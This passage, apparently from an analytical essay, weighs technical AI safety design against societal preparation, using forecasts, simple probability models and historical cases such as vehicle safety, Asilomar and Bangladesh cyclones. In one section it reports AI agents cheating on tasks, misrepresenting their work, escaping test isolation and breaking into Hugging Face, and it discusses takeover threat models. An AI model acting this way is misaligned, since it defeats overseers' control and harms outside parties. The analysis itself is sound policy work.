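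This calculation is also uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent range for *r* includes values below 1. The estimates come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger computers. The calculation also assumes that nothing else limits progress. The limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if researchers need ever larger experiments as models grow, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

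The ratio *r* corresponds to the first of the three responses in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which they set at 1. The threshold depends heavily on this uncertain number. A value of 1.4 would lower the threshold from 15 to about 11 percent per point, and 1.9 would lower it to about 8 percent, in which case the improvement might already sustain itself. The comparison is rough because the two groups measure research effort differently.

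The time needed for each round of improvement also limits growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't run away towards infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a developer that has to train every generation from scratch could produce at most four a year, however clever its AI researchers are. It might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without running away, and that could still be too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

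Forecasts vary widely. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Clark works at Anthropic, and both companies profit if people believe such forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the independent forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. But in August 2025, a panel of experts gave only a 20 percent chance that a standard measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and a panel of leading forecasters gave 8 percent.

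More data may not lead these people to agree. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that they may interpret the same evidence differently because they make different assumptions about how AI research works.

Goertzel's "semi-hard takeoff" fits this evidence best so far. Hibbard was right that people would have years to watch AI approach human ability, and his guess of decades for the first intelligent machines was reasonable. But his reason for that guess now looks weak, because language models learned to do much of their makers' coding without first learning about the world through sight and touch. Yudkowsky was right to take rapid self-improvement seriously. But if the 17-month estimate is close, that self-improvement would be far slower than the week he later imagined, and would begin only after AI had taken over all the research.

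### Whether one developer could pull ahead

For now, there is no single "first" AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that their staff use AI in most of their technical work. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues say this kind of spread could help preserve checks on power.

A four-month lead is small only at the present pace. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and its rivals stayed four months behind, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. Hibbard was confident that nobody could keep important algorithms secret for long, but at that pace even a short delay could give the leader a large advantage. The real gap may also be larger than published scores suggest, because companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them.

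Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. In that case, Yudkowsky would have been right that one system would pull ahead, and Hibbard right to ask who owned it.

### Whether there was anything to fight over

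Companies with ordinary commercial aims have built AI systems that do most of the companies' programming, although Yudkowsky expected people with selfish aims to fail at building AI. These systems are useful to their owners even though nobody has solved alignment, so it already matters who owns them.

They also do things nobody asked for. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they set up a shared message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was much closer to the accident Yudkowsky feared than to a rich organization getting what it wanted.

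In his argument with Muehlhauser, Hibbard expected machines to learn about human values from examples, much as they had learned language better from real usage than from linguists' rules. Language models have largely confirmed this. But a model that cheats on a task can often tell that its user wouldn't want it to, which illustrates Muehlhauser's point that knowing what people want doesn't ensure the motivation to do it.

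Yudkowsky's doubt about inspectors is still reasonable, since nobody can yet read a system's values reliably from its design. But officials can decide many things without doing so, such as how quickly a company may expand its automated research, who may use the results, and whether a person has to approve the training of each new model. People's interests conflict on all of these, so there is something to vote on.

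Yudkowsky also asked whether settling such conflicts would be worth overriding more competent builders. That depends on the rules, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion uncertain but argue that governments should begin preparing now, first by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing, how people supervise the systems, and what has gone wrong. They could also require independent experts to test systems before a company uses them internally, or place inspectors inside the company. One model for this is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hibbard made the same comparison with nuclear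 energy in 2003.

Pistillo and colleagues also put reporting first, because companies now choose what to disclose and each uses its own measures. They want a US government standards centre to draw up common measures, with particular attention to which reviews and decisions companies have handed over to AI.

Chan and colleagues' next priority is being able to slow an explosion down. A government could limit how fast capabilities may rise, or let a company continue only if it monitors its automated research properly. It could also prepare ways to pause particular work in a data centre, and make companies run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Countries could share information about incidents and develop tools to check that others are keeping their agreements. The group also suggests paying for alignment research if companies don't do enough of it.

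Their last priority is to help society adapt. They recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and better medical defences against engineered diseases. They want officials to use AI to respond faster, and citizens to have AI that helps them detect and challenge the state's unlawful uses of AI.

Most of these proposals are options to consider and set no thresholds or deadlines, so legislators would still have to do the difficult drafting. They also don't overcome Yudkowsky's objection that rules can't make a project safe if its researchers don't know how. A pause or limit gives researchers more time to learn, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

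Hibbard was willing to delay regulation until machines showed real intelligence. Chan and colleagues think that would be too late, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and an intelligence explosion might not last that long.

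## What "matters more" can mean, and how far one can replace the other

People who argue about technical design and societal preparation don't always mean the same thing by "matters more". They may mean that a good outcome is impossible without the one they favor, that it explains more of the difference between good and bad outcomes, or that an extra year of work on it would do more good. Someone can believe one of these and reject the other two.

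### Necessary conditions

Yudkowsky argues mainly that good technical design is necessary. If he is right, nobody can get a good outcome from a badly designed superintelligence, however well they govern themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue partly that social preparation is necessary, because a dictator could misuse a well-designed superintelligence. Both claims can be true, in which case a good outcome requires both design and preparation, and it makes no sense to ask which it needs more.

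Knowing that something is necessary doesn't tell us whether to work on it. A fire needs both wood and oxygen, but campers gather only wood because the oxygen is already there. Similarly, if ordinary training produced safe AI systems, safe design would still be necessary, but more research on it would achieve little. A measure can also be well worth the effort without being necessary. Seat belts are worth wearing, for example, even though most car journeys would end safely without them.

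### Explaining the difference between outcomes

Biologists had a similar argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) described two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. According to BlueSci's *You are your genes and your environment*, the psychologist Donald Hebb made the same point by asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle.

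Some questions of this kind have answers. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then compare the two. Neither force depends on the other. Nobody has laws like these for AI, and the benefit of a safe system depends on what people do with it.

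Statisticians often ask a different question: what accounts for the differences among many outcomes? A textbook illustration, Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, describes two groups of rectangles. In one group the areas differ because the lengths differ, and in the other because the widths differ. So the question can be answered only for a particular group of rectangles.

The same would be true of civilizations that build advanced AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their chances of a good outcome are these:

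| | Prepared society | Unprepared society |
|---|---|---|
| Safe system | 90% | 30% |
| Unsafe system | 15% | 5% |

Imagine many such civilizations, half of them prepared, with safe systems equally common among the prepared and the unprepared. If half the systems are safe, design accounts for about 57 percent of the variance (the usual statistical measure of spread) in these chances, and preparation accounts for 28 percent. The rest comes from their interaction, because preparation helps much more when the system is safe. If nine in ten systems are safe and the table stays the same, design accounts for only 22 percent and preparation for 73 percent.

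Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. If only one in ten of these civilizations has a safe system, most have a poor chance, so their chances don't differ much. Giving all of them safe systems would more than double the variance, because their chances would then depend heavily on preparation.

His main worry was that people would use such figures to decide what to do. Differences in a trait can be entirely genetic in one population, yet a simple change of environment may alter the trait completely, which is why doctors can treat inherited disorders of metabolism. Similarly, even if design explained every difference between AI systems so far, an untried law or treaty could still change the outcome.

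We can learn how causes work from the statistics when their effects add together. In the table they don't, because preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by 60 points if the system is safe and by 10 points if it isn't. If preparation added 20 points in both cases, we could state its effect without knowing anything about the system. Lewontin complained that researchers often assume effects add because it is convenient.

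There is also no real population of intelligence explosions to measure, so anyone who says that design explains more of the difference between outcomes has to imagine a range of possible futures. If they imagine futures in which AI systems vary widely but societies are much the same, they'll find that design explains nearly everything because of the range they chose.

### The value of a little more effort

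It is more useful to ask what extra effort would achieve, since people can act on the answer. Let *a* be the chance that the system is safe, *b* the chance that society handles a safe system well, and *c* the chance that society survives an unsafe one. The chance of a good outcome is then *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A small gain in *a* is worth *b* − *c*, because it replaces an unsafe system with a safe one. A small gain in *b* is worth *a*, since it helps only if the system is safe. A small gain in *c* is worth 1 − *a*, since it helps only if the system is unsafe. With *b* at 60 percent and *c* at 10 percent, which are the averages from the invented table above, one extra percentage point has the following effects:

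| Chance that the system is safe (*a*) | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one more point of *a* | Gain from one more point of *b* | Gain from one more point of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 35% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 55% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

If the system will probably be unsafe, preparing to survive it is worth the most and preparing to use a safe system well is worth the least. The order reverses if the system will probably be safe, and all three gains are equal if the chance of safety is 50 percent. Two people who agree on how everything works can therefore recommend opposite kinds of preparation, because one thinks engineers are more likely to make the system safe.

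With these values of *b* and *c*, design never ranks first alone. That would require *b* − *c* to be larger than both *a* and 1 − *a*. Someone who puts *b* at 95 percent and *c* at zero would rank design first for any *a* between 5 and 95 percent. This is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2008. He expected whoever solved the technical problem to choose fair values, and expected nobody to survive an unsafe superintelligence.

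These are gains per percentage point, and a point may be much easier to gain in one place than in another. The design side argues that no one can raise *c* at all. That is a claim about feasibility, since a point of *c* would be extremely valuable if someone could gain it. If *a* is 10 percent and *c* can't be raised, a point of design is worth five times as much as a point of *b*, which easily makes design the better investment. But if *c* can be raised, a point of it is worth 1.8 points of design. Design is then the better investment only if a point of *c* takes more than 1.8 times as much effort as a point of design.

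Barak thinks people can raise *c* by making sure that aligned systems have most of the computing power. MIRI's proposed halt would raise it by keeping developers from building the unsafe system. The earlier calculation about a halt uses the same formula, with *b* set to 100 percent and the chance of a lasting halt in place of *c*.

Larger changes show how far one kind of work can replace another. Start with *a* at 10 percent, where the chance of a good outcome is 15 percent:

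- Raising *a* to 90 percent adds 40 points, and raising *b* from 60 to 90 percent adds 3. Doing both adds 67 points, far more than the sum.
- Raising *c* from 10 to 50 percent adds 36 points. Doing this as well as raising *a* to 90 percent adds 44 points, far less than the sum of 76.

So the ability to survive unsafe AI can partly replace safe design, but the ability to use safe AI well can't, because it helps little until somebody has built a safe system. Calling both "societal preparation" hides this difference. Secure hospitals and medical stockpiles mostly raise *c*, while constitutional limits on who may command an obedient AI mostly raise *b*.

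The formula leaves out a lot. It treats every outcome as either good or bad, and it covers one system when there may be thousands. It also assumes that changing one of *a*, *b* and *c* doesn't change the others.

### How preparation and design affect each other

Safe design takes money and time, so the chance that a system is safe depends partly on the society where it is built. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with the most institutional support and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. Plan D falls between these. In it, a small team inside an AI company uses limited computing power to get safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a reasonably safe handover to them. These are one person's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, political will and company leadership greatly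 affect safety.

A society that is careful in one respect may well be careful in others. Suppose a careful society has an 80 percent chance of building a safe system and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If the careful society is also the prepared one in the table above, its chance of a good outcome is 75 percent, compared with 10 percent for the careless society, a difference of 65 points. If both had a 50 percent chance of building a safe system, the difference would be 35 points. The other 30 points come from engineers who do better work because society gave them the time, money or orders to do it. We could credit those points to either design or preparation, and no fact settles which.

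In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) gives a reason to expect too little of this support. He points out that safety that protects everyone from extinction is a common good, so nobody has enough incentive to pay for it. A company that spends a billion dollars on reducing the risk to humanity bears the whole cost and gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

Better design can also make the social problem harder. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns that alignment work can increase large-scale risks from AI. For example, people plotting a coup would benefit from machines that reliably obey. Suppose that raising *a* from 50 to 60 percent lowered *b* from 60 to 50 percent, with *c* still at 10 percent. The chance of a good outcome would fall from 35 to 34 percent, even though the system was more likely to be safe.

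### How large an efficiency gap society can cover

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks success on one side can compensate for weakness on the other, but only up to a point. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, he describes technical success as building AI that is efficient and safe. A system is efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build. It is safe if it does what its users would want, and in particular if those users keep control of most of the money and influence it gains.

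If engineers can build AI systems that are both safe and efficient, Christiano thinks the most serious concerns about AI go away, however badly society coordinates. If they can't, the best unsafe system will achieve more than a safe one at the same cost. This difference is called the efficiency gap, or the alignment tax. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with it. People can find ways to use safe systems despite the tax, for example by agreeing that everyone will do so, or researchers can reduce the tax.

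The gap can grow even if safety methods don't get worse. Suppose an AI system does a task for $90 and a person checks the work for $10. The check adds about 11 percent to the cost. If the AI's cost later falls to $1 and the check still costs $10, the checked system costs eleven times as much as the unchecked one. Christiano therefore expects that efficient systems will eventually have to use almost no human labour.

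Users may choose an unsafe system because it earns them more, even if it diverts some of the proceeds to its own goals. Some users may share those goals, or accept payment from someone who does. If unsafe systems are much more productive, the resources invested in them grow faster than everyone else's, and people gradually lose influence.

Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the unsafe systems' relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. He gets the lower figure by comparing them with average economic growth, and the higher one by comparing them with the returns on other investments. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If ordinary resources grow continuously at a rate *g* and the unsafe ones grow *k* times as fast, the unsafe ones' relative size grows by a factor of *e* to the power (*k* − 1)*gt* over *t* years. With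 *k* at 10 and *t* at 10 years, growth of 3.8 percent gives about 30, and growth of 7.7 percent gives about 1,000.

At those rates, unsafe systems that began with a thousandth of the world's resources would have about 3 percent after ten years in the slower case and about half in the faster one. If safe systems were 90 percent as efficient as unsafe ones, the same formula gives the unsafe ones a gain of only 4 to 9 percent in relative influence over the decade.

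Christiano thinks society has a good chance of managing if unsafe AI systems are 10 percent more efficient than safe ones, but probably couldn't manage a tenfold gap. Informal pressure can make up for a small gap. Many engineers would rather work on projects that help people, so unsafe projects would have slightly more trouble hiring, and the technology for safe systems would be slightly better. Regulation would only have to make unsafe projects a little harder, and it might be enough if only the countries with the most efficient industries regulated. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, governments would have to forgo enormous gains and trust their rivals to do the same. Christiano compares this to nuclear disarmament and would be surprised if governments managed it.

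He concludes that researchers should aim to raise the efficiency of safe systems from 10 percent to 90 percent. He considers this more valuable than going from 1 to 10 percent, because society would probably fail at either level. The last few points matter less, because society can probably cover the remaining gap.

A hard takeoff changes this advice, because the first developer might take over the world before anyone else caught up. That developer could use a very inefficient safe system, which might need ten weeks to take over where an unsafe one would need one week, but only if the nearest rival is more than nine weeks behind. The valuable improvement is then raising the safe system's efficiency from almost zero to about 10 percent. Christiano thinks such a takeoff is unlikely.

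So a hard takeoff would make efficiency less important, although the system would still have to be safe. It would also replace the problem of coordinating many developers with the problem of trusting one. Christiano calls a takeover by the first developer an "easy social solution", but it solves only the problem of competition. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about whether the developer would use its power well.

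Christiano warns against relying on conclusions that depend heavily on his simple model. The model assumes that influence grows smoothly through investment, so it fits economic competition better than a sudden attack. It also assumes that people know which systems are unsafe. Customers and regulators can't agree to avoid a system if its faults don't show up until later.

### Knowing when to stop

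Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treats that knowledge as a separate requirement. Developers have to keep their most powerful system within the range they can build safely, and he describes three abilities that help. Safety progress extends the safe range. Risk evaluation shows where the range ends and how close developers are to that limit. Capability restraint lets them slow down or stop before they cross it.

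He compares the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a flashlight to find the slime, a heat lamp to melt it, and the patience to wait until it has melted. Patience and a better flashlight can't replace each other, because the explorers have to both see the slime and stop before they touch it.

All three abilities involve both engineers and the rest of society. Restraint, for example, includes caution inside a company, agreements between companies, boycotts and state enforcement. It has to cover every developer who could cause a disaster.

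Restraint can replace safety progress for a while. Carlsmith uses "victory" to mean that people get the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control, which eventually requires knowing how to build it safely. If they never learn how, restraint could still prevent disaster, but they would have to give up some of those benefits, an outcome he calls "costly non-failure". So restraint can replace safe design permanently if society is willing to accept losing those benefits and can keep anyone from abandoning restraint.

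How much restraint people need depends on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody knows. Carlsmith multiplies the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance that our civilization would cope with it, then adds the results. For example, if the problem is equally likely to be easy, moderate or very hard, and our chances of coping are 95, 50 and 5 percent respectively, the overall chance is 50 percent. Raising the chance in the moderate case to 80 percent would add 10 percentage points to the total, while raising it in the very hard case to 20 percent would add 5.

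Work aimed only at the worst case can therefore be a poor use of effort and can also do harm. People planning for a world in which anyone could turn an old phone into an unstoppable superintelligence might accept an extremely coercive global government. But Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to accepting death if it is.

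Carlsmith adds a fourth factor, "backdrop capacity", which covers how well a civilization functions in general, including its health, education, trustworthy institutions, and virtues such as wisdom and compassion. Goertzel's hope of improving people's states of mind is part of this factor. Carlsmith thinks these qualities affect the other three factors in many ways, often indirectly, but he doesn't estimate how much.

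AI systems could also strengthen restraint, for instance by helping governments negotiate and monitor a pause. But Carlsmith points out that if governments can already pause AI but lack the will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help.

His model puts all of AI's abilities on a single scale and gives each developer a single limit, whereas a system might be safe at programming and dangerous at biology. As he acknowledges, it also leaves out the possibility that a developer who knows how to build a system safely chooses not to, and that one developer's risks add to another's. The model covers only loss of control, so a safe system in the hands of a dictator would count as a success.

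### Several chances to stop a disaster

Societies can also stop a disaster after it has begun. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience, in the paper's narrower sense of the word, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or permanently preventing recovery. The probability of extinction from a given risk is the chance that prevention fails, times the chance that response then fails, times the chance that resilience then fails.

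Suppose those chances are 50, 50 and 20 percent. The probability of extinction is then 5 percent, and halving any one of the three chances would lower it to 2.5 percent. Taking ten points off the first chance would lower the probability of extinction only to 4 percent, while taking ten points off the last would lower it to 2.5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times we can halve each chance rather than how many points we can take off it.

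A chance close to 100 percent may be very hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid has struck, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so people should spend their money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

The design side makes a similar claim about superintelligence. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* includes the example of an AI system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system might grow too quickly for anyone to respond, and it could deliberately search for survivors. If response and resilience are both almost certain to fail, only prevention is worth much effort.

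Even then, the case for technical design is incomplete, because prevention includes more than design. The preventive measures that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend include international cooperation, safety norms for organizations that do risky work, insurance that makes those organizations pay for the damage they are likely to cause, and avoiding accident-prone technologies. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be unstoppable could reasonably put all their effort into a treaty.

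Other dangers from AI leave more time to respond. When harm spreads in many small steps, people who notice early and have a plan ready get several chances to contain it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, and a plan for a rogue AI similarly shouldn't depend on that AI.

They recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of working, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer run out and the same money then does more good elsewhere. This argument is strongest when the budget is large. A small charity may do better by spending everything on whichever layer has the cheapest improvements left.

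The calculation covers only extinction, so a permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of human influence wouldn't count as a failure. It also leaves out interactions between the layers. In the paper's example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience. Similarly, an AI company that kept its best model secret to prevent misuse could also keep it from the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

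One event can weaken several layers at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack had closed another airport, and the diverted planes had crowded this one so badly that aircraft had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. A war between countries that lead in AI could weaken several layers in the same way. Developers might cut short safety tests to keep up with the enemy, governments would be less likely to share warnings, and hospitals and power grids might already be under attack when an AI system got out of control.

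## What earlier technologies and disasters show

The probabilities in the last few calculations are mostly invented, because there is no record of past intelligence explosions. For older dangers, researchers have tried to measure how much technical design and societal preparation reduced the harm. Engineers could redesign cars and biologists could weaken the bacteria they experimented on, but people could only protect themselves from cyclones and from viruses that were already spreading. The machines of the British Industrial Revolution did what their builders intended, yet many workers may have waited decades to benefit.

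### Persuading drivers or redesigning cars

William Haddon, a doctor who was the first head of the US government's road-safety agency, thought people had spent too much effort trying to change drivers' behavior. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) distinguishes active protection, which people have to use, from passive protection, which works whatever they do. Telling everyone to boil their water is active protection, while purifying the public supply is passive. A seat belt is active because somebody has to fasten it on every trip, while an airbag is passive because it inflates by itself.

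Persuasion had a poor record of getting people to wear seat belts. In one community with two cable television systems, researchers showed professionally made messages about seat belts to viewers on only one system. Those viewers saw the messages many times but didn't wear their belts any more often. Carmakers added buzzers and warning lights to 1972 models, but most people found ways around them.

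Later reviews of driver education also found little benefit. In 2001, Ian Roberts and Irene Kwan reviewed three trials of driver education in schools. They found no good evidence that the lessons prevented crashes, but the lessons did lead some teenagers to start driving earlier. In 2005, Katharine Ker and colleagues reviewed 24 randomized trials of extra training for licensed drivers. In the trials that counted crashes, trained drivers had about 2 percent fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

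A more forceful design worked better. In 1974 models, a lock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. In early results, about half of drivers in these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. But many drivers hated the locks, and later that year Congress barred the government from requiring them. AI developers could face the same trouble if their models refused so many requests that customers left or complained to legislators.

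Baker and Haddon also warn against choosing a remedy based on what causes the most accidents. Drunk drivers cause many fatal crashes, but a guardrail protects them as well as sober drivers whose brakes fail. Likewise, the best remedy for an AI accident might have little to do with its main cause. Better engineering could prevent an accident that a reckless company would otherwise cause, and a law could stop a company from releasing a flawed model.

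Passive protection works without any action by the driver, but it depends heavily on legislators. Baker and Haddon point out that American safety standards did not apply to cars that American companies sold abroad. Engineers already knew how to make those cars safer, but no government required the companies to do so.

### How many lives safer vehicles saved

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. He made the estimate for the road-safety agency, which was therefore assessing the results of its own rules, but he based it on decades of crash records.

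Kahane works backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose 381 drivers wearing belts die in frontal collisions in cars with airbags. The agency's studies of individual technologies imply that 510 would have died without the airbags, 879 if they hadn't worn belts either, and 1,000 if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960. Together, the three technologies saved 619 people. If Kahane removed them in a different order, the total would be the same, but each technology's share might change.

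Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81 percent over the whole period. Kahane divides this fall into two parts, which multiply. One is the risk from the vehicle itself, assuming the same drivers, roads and medical care. The other is everything else, which he gets by dividing the overall death rate by the vehicle risk. With 1960 as 100, the figures are roughly these:

| Year | Risk from the vehicle | Everything else | Deaths per mile |
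|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
| 2012 | 44 | 43 | 19 |

Over the whole period, safer vehicles and everything else contributed almost equally to reducing the risk. But until 1983, safer vehicles cut it by 13 percent and everything else by 49 percent, while after 1983, safer vehicles cut it by 49 percent and everything else by 16 percent. Someone comparing the two in 1983 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who looked only at the following three decades.

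"Everything else" is also a poor measure of societal preparation. It includes new motorways, drink-driving laws and faster ambulances, but also changes that nobody made to improve safety. For example, the large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its most dangerous driving years, and women, who have fewer fatal crashes, did more of the driving. Such trends can hide the effect of deliberate measures. The share of deaths that involved a drunk driver fell from over 40 percent in 1984 to 31 percent in 2012, yet the index for everything else barely changed.

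### Seat belts and the laws that made people wear them

The vehicle figures improved gradually except between 1984 and 1988, when the number of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 to about 11,300. This happened because state governments passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and millions of people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

Kahane counts the lives saved by greater belt use as part of the benefit of vehicle technology. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means the 56 percent fall in vehicle risk wasn't achieved by engineers alone. In 2012, belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives saved, far more than any other technology. As with Lewontin's mortar and bricks, we can't divide the credit for those lives between the engineers who designed the belts and the legislators who required people to wear them.

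The history supports Haddon's preference for passive protection, since airbags and better steering columns saved thousands of people a year without requiring them to do anything. But he expected too little from active protection, because laws changed people's behaviour even though education and reminders hardly did. For AI, this suggests that a safety feature users can switch off may still be worth building if somebody can enforce its use. Enforcement is much easier for a company that runs its model on its own computers than for the developer of an open-weight model.

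Road safety took a long time to improve, however. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, but in 1975 the vehicle risk index was still above 90, partly because so many older cars were on the road. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, was in all new cars by 2012 but in only about a fifth of the cars people were driving. A company can update an AI model for all of its users in a day, but researchers would have far less time to find out which updates worked. Kahane's agency could compare thousands of crashes in cars built just before and just after a change.

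### Weakened bacteria and laboratory rules

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying, say, tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone the experiments they considered most dangerous. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

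Their statement combined physical containment, such as filtered air and restricted entry to laboratories, with biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments would need more of both, and scientists would not yet do the riskiest ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the statement into detailed rules for the research it funded.

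The rules let one kind of protection partly replace the other. For some experiments with primate DNA, scientists could use a weakened strain of bacteria in a laboratory at the highest security level, or work one level down if animal tests had confirmed that the strain was safe. They still needed both kinds of protection, so they couldn't use ordinary bacteria in a very secure laboratory or a very weak strain on an open bench.

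The geneticist Roy Curtiss led the work on the best-known weakened strain, chi-1776. It needed nutrients that are rare outside laboratories, and bile and sunlight killed it easily. An early version should have died without one of those nutrients, but it survived by producing a protective coat, so the team removed its ability to make the coat. The bacteria had overcome a carefully designed weakness without any intelligence, and the team found out because they could test the strain repeatedly while it was still harmless.

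The rules were needed even when the design was good, because a laboratory in a hurry might not use the safe strain. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, were found to have used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified in their work on the insulin gene. They said they had destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus was. Such results suggest that the danger was small from the start, so the weakened strains and the rules may have contributed little to the clean safety record that Kurzweil praised.

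The case shows that scientists can agree to pause, use the time to build safer tools, and relax the limits when tests allow it. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories were involved, one government agency paid for much of the work, and the pause lasted less than a year. AI companies have far more money at stake, and no funder can set rules for all of them.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

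In November 1970, a cyclone drove the sea over the low coast of what is now Bangladesh and killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people. Cyclone Sidr, another very strong storm, hit the country in 2007 and killed about 3,400 people by the official count, or 4,234 according to a 2012 review by Ubydul Haque and colleagues. The 1970 cyclone killed about 70 to 150 times as many people as Sidr, depending on the estimates used, although the population had roughly doubled by 2007.

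Haque and colleagues credit early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments and greater public awareness. The government and the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme after the 1970 disaster, and its tens of thousands of volunteers went from village to village passing on warnings. Warnings and shelters depend on each other, because people need somewhere to go and must leave in time to get there.

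A survey after a 1991 cyclone suggests how much strong buildings helped. Caroline Bern and colleagues interviewed survivors about 1,123 people in the affected area. About 22 percent of those who didn't reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. This comparison may overstate the buildings' effect, because the people who reached them may have been stronger or lived farther from the sea. Many of the dead were young children and older women, who would have found it hardest to run through rising water.

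The 1991 cyclone in Bangladesh killed about 140,000 people, nineteen years after the volunteer programme began. The country had warnings, volunteers and some shelters, but too few people reached safety. The existence of a programme was a very poor measure of the country's readiness.

Part of the later improvement was also luck. In a 2009 study, Bimal Paul found that Sidr did less damage than the 1991 cyclone partly because of where and when it came ashore and how long it lasted. The authorities evacuated about 2.4 million people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. The storm killed a few dozen people in Bangladesh, but it hit India harder. Storms differ too much for us to measure what preparation achieved simply by comparing death tolls.

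Even so, neighbouring Myanmar shows what can happen without such preparation. Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The coast had few shelters, and the military government did little to evacuate people. The storms and coasts differed, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the death toll.

Bangladesh is the clearest evidence that resilience can save many lives when nobody can stop or weaken the hazard. In terms of the earlier formula, the country greatly raised *c*, the chance of surviving an unsafe system. That is encouraging for AI dangers that pass, as a storm does, such as a wave of automated attacks on hospitals that ends when defenders repair the software. But people can leave a cyclone shelter after a day or two because the storm has moved on, so Bangladesh is much weaker evidence that resilience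 would help against a machine that takes control and keeps it.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

In October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first but then had one of the worst pandemics of any rich country. Early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

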